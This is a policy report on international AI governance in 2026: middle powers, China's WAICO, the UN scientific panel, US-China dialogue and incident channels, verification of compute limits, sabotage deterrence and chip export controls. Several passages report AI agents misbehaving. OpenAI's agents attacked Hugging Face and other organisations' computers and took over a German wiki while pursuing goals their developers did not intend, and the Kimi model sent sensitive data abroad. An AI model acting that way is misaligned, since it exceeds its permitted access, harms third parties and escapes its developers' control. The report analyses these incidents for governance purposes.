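Even real agreement on farming may be little evidence that countries can agree on frontier AI or weapons. A country's weak rules for irrigation software mostly hurt its own farmers, but weak rules for a model that can attack computer networks put people everywhere at risk, so other governments need much stronger proof that the rules work. Governments can also share crop data without exposing military secrets. Of the proposed areas, only cybersecurity comes close to the difficult cases.

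The Cambridge researchers recommend learning from the pandemic, when governments put AI to use within months and wrote lasting rules afterwards. Using AI first and writing lasting rules later is reasonable for hospital scheduling, where officials can correct a mistake, but it would be dangerous for a system that people might be unable to stop.

### Indonesia, Ethiopia and Taiwan

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls middle powers "technological swing states" if they have both technological capacity and the freedom to work with either the United States or China. Indonesia has more of this freedom than it has technological capacity. It belongs to ASEAN, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes as engaging in several directions. ASEAN has acknowledged China's plans for AI governance and promised to develop compatible rules with the United States. Indonesia has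 also joined China's new AI organisation.

To Indonesia, the United States and China look like two suppliers competing for a customer. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, and it can ask each side for better prices, training or local data centres because the other is also making offers. David Sacks's test counts how much of the world uses American technology, and by that test countries like Indonesia decide the result. But Indonesia can only choose among the products on offer. It has little say over how American or Chinese companies train their most powerful models, and it would lose much of its bargaining power if its banks and power grid came to depend on one supplier.

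The date of AGI may matter less to a lower-income country such as Ethiopia than who will train its engineers, whether AI works well in Amharic, and who profits from Ethiopian data. The African Union argues that states should control data generated on their national networks. Its members fear that foreign companies will take African data, use it to build AI and sell the results back to Africa.

Ethiopia has little leverage alone. It could offer access to data in return for technology or local infrastructure, but a company that disliked its terms could go elsewhere, so the African Union's 55 members would do better to negotiate together. Ethiopia can also vote with other developing countries at the UN, though this has limits too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that a bloc of 134 developing countries wanted governments to have some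 influence over the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but richer countries fiercely opposed this, and the panel became formally independent.

Taiwan has far more leverage than either, and far more to fear. A commentary in Taiwan News describes Taiwan, Japan and South Korea as the pillars of AI hardware. Taiwan makes chips, Japan makes the equipment that chip factories need, and South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips use. A long interruption to production in any of the three would slow AI development in both the United States and China. People in Taiwan see the contest as a reason for other countries to protect the island or to seize it.

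This leverage is hard to use. If Taiwan stopped supplying American companies, it would endanger the American support it relies on for defence. It could more safely attach conditions to sales, especially if Japan and South Korea did the same and left buyers with fewer alternatives. The commentary urges the three to cooperate on AI governance, starting with regular exchanges between regulators.

The Netherlands has no leading AI laboratory, but as a supplier it has helped determine how much computing power China has. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back a licence to ship one to China, and Chinese chipmakers have struggled to catch up since. Because the United States pushed for this decision, the case is stronger evidence that suppliers matter than that they act independently.

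Studies of documents can easily miss this kind of influence. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and it belongs to only two of the eight bodies in the Cambridge studies, the WTO and APEC.

### China's plan for a world AI organisation

China's government presents itself as the defender of countries left out of the AI race. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China later added a plan to help other countries develop AI skills. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

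Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the new organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If China divided them equally among the 134 countries in their UN bloc, each would get seven or eight a year, which would help a small ministry but would not produce a national AI industry.

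Chinese publications and scholars also criticise the race framing. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest column in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that talk of a race is "not politically neutral", because American companies use it to ask for data centres and lighter regulation. It describes a security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then seem to justify more restrictions. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that AI development depends on research and supply chains that cross borders, and that a race rewards speed over safety and makes even defensive measures look hostile.

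Xiao adds that an AI failure could look like a deliberate attack, leaving leaders little time to find out which it was. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether China was behind a cyberattack. Xiao suggests that the two countries rehearse such failures in joint or parallel scenario exercises.

These criticisms are largely sound, but China's own 2017 plan described AI as an international competition and sought a first-mover advantage.

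China's proposals also serve its own interests. China Economic Review describes WAICO as part of a push to shape the rules for technology outside the UN system. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), stresses that the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Even if it does, a headquarters in Shanghai makes it easier for China to set the agenda. Engineers who train on Chinese models are more likely to buy them later. China also has an obvious reason to describe AI as a public good that everyone should share, because it faces American export controls.

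China's interest in WAICO does not discredit the organisation any more than American companies' interests discredit what they say about an AI race. The White House's plan to sell complete packages of American AI to allies serves American interests just as plainly, and a poor country may reasonably accept help from both China and the United States. A good test of WAICO would be whether its other members can overrule China, for example by publishing safety tests that embarrass a Chinese company. Xinhua describes the organisation's aims as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but does not mention any power to carry out inspections.

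In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" game, Brazil was too afraid of the United States to support a Chinese counterproposal. In reality, Brazil signed China's agreement, which is a small piece of evidence about how third countries behave. However, signing broad principles is much less risky than opposing Washington during a crisis.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN now has two AI bodies that include countries on every side of the competition. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel's 40 experts first met in March 2026. The panel summarises existing research every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss how to govern AI. Its first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make a government or company follow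 its advice.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises the panel's first assessment, published on 1 July. The panel described a dilemma for policymakers, who may act too late if they wait for firm scientific evidence before making rules. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports, so the shorter briefs may be more useful to governments than the annual reports.

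The first brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), came out on 21 September and dealt with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It identifies three conditions for losing control of AI: a system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. The panel concluded that all three were present in the attack. It warned that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not predict a more serious loss of control.

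The AI panel's assessments matter most to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. A minister in Addis Ababa can now read an assessment by experts from every region instead of relying on OpenAI or the US or Chinese government. But the panel's faster pace leaves less time for review. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment, which allows extensive review. The AI panel reports annually, and its briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

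Critics have also questioned the panel's independence and approach. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Governments that copied that definition into law might find it harder to hold a company responsible for what its system did. The September brief partly answers this concern by questioning current training methods and basic security practices as well as the agents' behaviour.

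### Do only countries with frontier AI matter?

The case for considering only the United States and China is that other countries have little computing power. RAND estimated in 2025 that they shared 11% of the world's total. Vashistha (2026) criticizes this situation in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writing that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI. A statement from ASEAN would probably not slow down a laboratory that was a month away from superintelligence.

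Supply chains are the best evidence that other countries matter. The United States and China both depend on equipment from countries that have no frontier laboratory, and the Dutch decision of 2019 affected China's computing power for years. Any forecast of who will reach AGI first should therefore consider what the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might do.

Influence through markets is real but weaker. Companies that want European customers have to follow the EU's AI Act, even if they train their models in California. But they can withhold a product from Europe, which would hurt European users too, and the Act does not cover systems that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Market power therefore matters a great deal in competition for sales but much less in a race to AGI.

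AI standards have spread widely but have had the least effect on frontier AI. Governments adopted the OECD's AI principles as non-binding in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them and national strategies referred to them. Turobov takes this as evidence that whoever hosts the discussion shapes later rules. But the principles did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking other organisations' computers in 2026. A standard is more likely to affect frontier AI if a supplier or a large market makes it a condition of doing business.

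Countries can also matter because AI accidents may harm them even when they are not competing to build the systems involved. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over a German software wiki. A government that considers only who wins the competition would overlook most of the people such an accident could harm.

Other countries can bargain with the United States and China only while those two still need their chips, customers and data. If AGI is only a year or two away, waiting for cooperation on farming to build the trust needed for cooperation on frontier AI would take up much of that time.

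## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what would make agreements hold?

The UN's AI bodies can advise governments but not bind them, so any limit on the most advanced AI depends mainly on what the United States and China will accept. By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to talk regularly about AI, to open a channel for AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They had not agreed to limit what AI either country may build or to let anyone inspect it.

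### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Xi and Biden began discussing AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and officials from both countries held talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on accounts from four people who attended the Geneva talks, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

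On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks in 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The promise is easy to keep, since no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval.

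The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed. The Asia Society mainly blames their staffing. Generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials ran the talks, and neither government involved an institution that both understood frontier models and had authority over them.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments published different accounts of the meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and sales of beef and poultry, but nothing on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

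American officials did discuss AI in their remarks to reporters. Trump said that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but no signed text appeared, according to The Next Web. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The China scholar Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

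The talks began at least two months later than Bessent had suggested. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place during September's trade negotiations in the United States. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments announced the same two measures: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

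The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue differed even on what to call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept calling the technology artificial intelligence.

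A bigger gap is that the White House did not define "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give. A week later, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The governments had apparently agreed to have a channel before agreeing what to send through it. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had started.

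Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

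The Chinese account contains neither claim. In it, Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence" (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xi may well agree with Bessent's version of the conversation, but so far only the American side has given it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

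| Meeting | What a government published | What officials only described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (both governments) | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments on AI (China only) | Guardrails, and a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (both governments) | A process for notifying each other |
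| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for coordination and human control, and Trump's for cooperation (China's account) | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

### Rivalry in the same weeks

The two governments kept competing throughout. In late October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new limits cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

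In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow global rules that control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal for coordination. Kratsios had taken a similar position to Trump's after the September summit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Some technology still moved between American and Chinese companies. In October, Amazon's cloud service began offering a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the American chip designer Qualcomm agreed with Huawei to share patents, including some on AI.

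China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the chip restrictions, and the United States did not offer to lift them in return for progress on safety. The two countries can therefore compete and cooperate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But nothing they have agreed so far requires either to develop AI more slowly, and neither is known to have accepted a safety measure that would do so.

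*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans also kept export controls out of the talks on the system. This protects the talks from the chip dispute, but it also prevents the United States from offering looser controls, which China would most like in exchange for a concession. That matters little for a telephone line but a great deal for a more ambitious agreement.

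### Which risks do both governments share?

Michael Chase and William Marcellino (RAND, August 2025) consider the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation in five national security problems that AGI could cause. These are a decisive weapon that emerges suddenly, a shift in the balance of national power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability while countries pursue the technology.

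The prospect of a decisive weapon or a shift in power mostly gives governments reasons to compete, because one country's gain is largely the other's loss. They have a much clearer shared interest in keeping weapons from non-experts and keeping AI under human control. A virus that a terrorist group designs with an AI model would kill people in both countries, and neither government gains if an American company's agents take over computers in Shanghai. Instability gives governments reasons both to compete and to cooperate, since one that fears a surprise attack may want more weapons as well as a hotline to the other side.

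Bessent described much the same list in October. The September talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. This was a change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegates had treated uncontrolled agents as a theoretical risk. Bessent attributes the change to incidents such as one in which Kimi, Moonshot's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He says the Chinese had not realised until then how powerful their own open models were. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, but it is plausible that an accident at home persuaded the Chinese after American warnings had failed to.

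One country can bear most of the burden of addressing a shared danger. Keeping powerful models from criminals would probably mean releasing fewer open-weight models, which China's leading companies rely on to win users abroad. Most leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Chinese negotiators are therefore likely to notice that a "protocol" against proliferation would restrict Moonshot much more than OpenAI.

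### What would an incident channel need?

An incident channel is the easiest of the possible agreements because it requires no inspections and works only when both sides want to use it. The proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, is for something light but formal, which it considers relatively achievable. It would still take several steps to build:

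1. The governments agree which events count. "An AI agent is attacking computers abroad and its developer cannot stop it" is clear enough to act on, while "a serious AI incident" is not.
2. Companies tell their own government quickly. OpenAI knew about its agents before any ministry did, and an American official cannot warn Beijing about an event that a company is still keeping quiet.
3. Each government names an office that answers at any hour and employs people who understand the message.
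4. The sender includes evidence that the receiver can check, such as the addresses of the affected machines or a sample of the agents' code.
5. The receiver has a plan for shutting those machines down, and both offices practise.

The fourth step is the hardest politically. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) asks how the two countries would tell whether an autonomous system's attack came from a malfunction, from criminals or from a state. Calling the attack an accident doesn't settle the matter, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. Evidence makes the warning believable, but it also reveals to a rival which weakness the agents exploited and how badly an American laboratory had lost control. Officials will be tempted to wait until they know more, and agents can spread far in the meantime.

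The third step has a poor history. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, even though a telephone line existed. Washington and Moscow have had better experiences with routine contact. Under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters, so the people involved already knew each other when something went wrong. A US-China channel used every month for small incidents would be more likely to work in a crisis than one left unused for three years.

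Fudan University notes that trade negotiators have been the main coordinators of the AI talks since May. This may help because they meet often, unlike the Geneva diplomats. But they are no better placed than generalist diplomats to judge whether a model has escaped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests bringing in AI developers for their technical expertise, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

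### Could the two countries test models in the same way?

Shared testing would require more openness than a hotline. The governments would first have to choose a danger to test for, such as a model guiding a novice through making a pathogen. They would then have to agree on a method and a passing score, test their own companies' models, and exchange results. Each government would also have to decide whether to believe the other's results.

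Open-weight models offer a way round part of this problem, because both governments can download the same model, such as Kimi K3, run the same test on it and compare scores without revealing secrets. If the American testers record 40% dangerous answers and the Chinese testers 5%, their methods differ, and the two teams can work out how. Once their scores agree on open models, each has somewhat more reason to trust the other's results on closed ones. A government could still lie about a closed model or test a safer version than the one it uses.

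Some test results are also too revealing to share. From detailed scores for hacking, a rival could learn how good the other country's cyberweapons are. Sharing scores for help with biological weapons would alert it to a danger, so biology looks like a better place to begin. The Carnegie Endowment points out that some of the best protection against biological threats, such as better laboratory security, would have to be worldwide, though the United States and China could lay the foundation.

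Neither country has a strong base of routine testing. Bessent says American reviews of models are still voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to step in. In China, only five of ten leading developers published any safety evaluation with a new model over the past year, according to figures from the consultancy Concordia cited in a Jewish World Review column. Yicai proposes that the two countries recognise each other's standards for subjects such as privacy and labelling AI-generated content. This would save companies money and get officials used to working together, but it would do little about dangerous models.

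### What would a limit on development require?

Of these agreements, only a limit would slow anyone down, so it is the one each side has most reason to break. The governments would have to choose something to limit, declare what they already have, and make their companies obey. They would also need a way to detect cheating and a response to it. Other countries with enough chips would eventually have to join.

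Proposals to limit AI usually target computing power because it can be counted. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations (a one followed by 27 zeros), and a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. The table shows how long a violator would need to reach the limit. It assumes each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

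| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit | Power needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 1,400 megawatts |
| 100,000 | Nine and a half months | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | Nearly eight years | 14 megawatts |

Inspectors would concentrate on sites of around 100,000 chips, which use as much power as more than 100,000 American homes. A million chips need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so nobody could hide them for long. Ten thousand could fit in an ordinary industrial building, but they would compute too slowly to be worth hiding.

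Better training methods would weaken the limit every year. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, the same model needs an eighth as much computing after two years. The cheat with 10,000 chips could then train it in about a year. The two governments would regularly have to negotiate a lower limit, while each suspected the other of having the better methods.

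A cap on training would also not limit research by AI systems that have already been trained, since a laboratory could use its chips to run thousands of them as researchers without starting a forbidden training run. Amodei and Lifland both want a slowdown mainly because of this automated research. To limit it, inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for as well as how many there were.

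The Trump administration is not trying to negotiate a limit. When Axios asked Bessent about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." That leaves the decision to companies, and none can be sure its competitors will slow down too.

### What can inspectors check?

Inspectors can check physical things fairly well. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and ask later where it is. Satellites can photograph a large data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, and its electricity use shows roughly how much computing it is doing. Smuggled chips and small sites would escape some of these checks, but a programme big enough to overtake a superpower would be hard to hide completely.

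Software is much harder to check. A data center looks the same from outside whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a cyberweapon. A finished model is also tiny compared with the equipment that produced it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If a treaty required a country to delete a model, inspectors could not prove that every copy was gone.

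Closer inspection would answer more of these questions, but it would expose secrets. Records of how a company uses its chips could reveal training methods that its competitors want to know. Access to a model's weights would be riskier, because an inspector who copied them would have the model. Even a list of data centres is sensitive, because an adversary could use it to choose targets.

Nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty and found partial solutions. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited missile launchers instead of warheads, because satellites could count silos and submarines. Later treaties let inspectors view the front of a missile with its warheads under a cover, so they could count them without learning how they were built. Researchers have proposed a similar approach for AI, in which a data centre would regularly record a digital fingerprint of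 the model it was training. Inspectors could later pick a short stretch of the training at random, have a sealed computer repeat it, and check that the fingerprints matched. They would learn whether the operator had told the truth about the run without taking the model away. This has not yet worked at the scale of a frontier laboratory, and it does not address undeclared sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a treaty without inspections. It came into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI resembles biology more than missiles in that the same laboratory can do both harmless and dangerous work.

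The military understanding, as Bessent describes it, would be almost impossible to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve a drone strike in the morning, and a software update could remove the officer from the process by the afternoon. The word "involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons. An officer who has three seconds to approve each target is involved in the decision but doesn't really control it.

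Whether such a promise holds depends on what each country would gain by breaking it. Leaders want to decide whether to start a war, so both countries have their own reasons to keep a human in charge of launching a major operation. They have much less reason to keep a human in charge of every drone once a battle has begun, because the side without human control of its drones reacts faster.

Some analysts have proposed an "AI cartel", which would avoid part of the verification problem. In the simplest version, the leading countries would cooperate to keep the most dangerous AI from everyone else, without having to limit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when they were still building thousands of nuclear weapons. Bessent's idea of a protocol on non-state actors is the closest the United States and China have come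 to such a cartel.

A cartel would be easier to start than a mutual limit because neither leader would have to trust the other to stop. But one member could defeat it by publishing a single model. It would also be awkward for China to help the United States withhold AI from developing countries a few months after founding an organisation to share it with them. A cartel would not address an accident at a member's own laboratory, which is where the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from.

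### Can the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage could partly substitute for a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would know this, none would try.

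The rivals would first spy on the project to see how far it had got. They could then corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack, attack the data centre's power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this position, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they suggest that states tell rivals in advance which actions would bring which response, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

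The threat is attractive because a state can make it without trusting anyone. Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of such an attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will prevent the race.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. A state can see a nuclear attack and still retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know when the project is close. If spies give the warning too late, the project can't be stopped, and if they give it too early, one nuclear power attacks another over an ordinary product.

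It is also unclear how long sabotage would delay an AI project. A company can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and engineers can move a model to another site. Unless the attackers strike repeatedly, they might delay the project by weeks. A state that expects such attacks will disperse its data centres, bury them or keep them secret, which weakens the threat and makes any later inspections harder.

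The threat may not be believable either. An American president would have to risk war with China based on an intelligence estimate about software. When players who were behind in Intelligence Rising attacked, the danger of sabotage had evidently not stopped the leading player from going ahead, though real governments might be more careful.

Sabotage looks more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one. Governments that can inspect each other's largest sites are less likely to attack because of a false alarm, and the possibility of an attack gives both a reason to allow inspections. The strategy also depends on a recognisable final sprint in AI development. If AI keeps improving through thousands of ordinary products, an attack may never look justified.

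### Is Chatham House right that enforceable agreements are out of reach?

Before the autumn agreements, Chatham House argued that enforceable AI agreements were "politically untenable for both countries at present". In its view, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could pass a law at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Governments also depend on private companies to tell them what the companies are building. Chatham House thinks a durable system may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing would hurt politicians more than cooperating.

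The United States and China opened a regular dialogue and agreed on an incident channel within months of Chatham House writing that rivalry had brought discussions of global AI governance to a standstill. Rivalry may even have helped, because each government now takes the other's AI seriously enough to worry about its accidents.

Nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 is enforceable, because it includes no inspection, deadline for restraint or penalty. Trump's refusal in Shenzhen to accept global rules fits Chatham House's description of American policy. China's position is harder to judge, since no one appears to have offered it a form of inspection that doesn't require access to model weights, such as counting chips or measuring electricity use. Chatham House's objection applies to the most intrusive inspections and is much weaker against these methods.

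The prediction about a crisis also has some support. The September agreement followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Bessent attributes China's interest to its own experience with Kimi. So far, though, incidents on this scale have produced only a channel and a dialogue. Chatham House would presumably say that inspections would require a worse one, and by then a safety agreement might come too late to prevent the harm.

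Agreements that nobody can enforce can still last if both sides would keep them anyway, as with the promise on nuclear weapons. They are more likely to last if they have offices, staff and regular meetings. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

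The AI talks still depend a good deal on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, the two countries would never have a problem (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The earlier talks in Geneva did not outlast Biden's presidency. The new talks also go through the trade negotiators, whose tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi intend to keep the truce and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed, officials would have to keep talking about runaway AI during a trade war.

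## How does a wider analysis change a policy decision?

A wider analysis is worth a government's time only if it sometimes leads to a different decision. American export controls on advanced AI chips offer a test, since the United States revised them twice in 2026 and may soon do so again. It has three broad options:

- Keep tight controls, by withholding the best chips from China and enforcing the rules against smuggling and renting.
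- Loosen them, by letting Chinese companies buy better chips or rent them abroad freely.
- Offer a trade, in which the controls stay in place until China accepts limits on AI that inspectors can verify, and Chinese companies then get more computing power in stages.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The US government began restricting AI chips in October 2022 and has expanded the rules since "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest change by the law firm Morrison Foerster. American companies may not sell China their most advanced chips. Since January, officials have reviewed applications to sell it the H200 and weaker chips case by case, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

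A company that wants to sell H200 chips to China has to show that American customers will not wait longer for theirs, that an independent American laboratory has tested the shipment, and that the buyer will keep out unauthorised users. Its sales to China may not exceed half its American sales of the same chip. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer trains.

Chinese companies could get round these limits by renting chips in other countries, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance". Their foreign branches already needed licences to buy advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May, but this requirement did not cover renting.

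*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November and closed much of the remote-access gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a century on that many chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

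The legal trade in H200s had almost stopped by then. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then halted shipments without explaining why. China had also not approved large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

### Did the controls slow China down or speed up its chip industry?

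The controls probably did both, but nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Epoch AI's record of the gap between American and Chinese models begins in 2023, after the first controls, so the average lag of seven months is not evidence that they worked.

The effect on the supply of chips is clearer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls restrict its main ways of expanding.

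Chinese companies are also reporting delays. In November Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun attributes the slowdown to American controls. The November rule was too new to explain much of the slowdown, and Beijing's own import limits must account for some of the chip shortage. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could complete the same training run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks.

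Smuggling has weakened the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 1.1 million chips. By comparison, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s in the months before November.

Officials also underestimated Chinese engineers when they wrote the early rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow.

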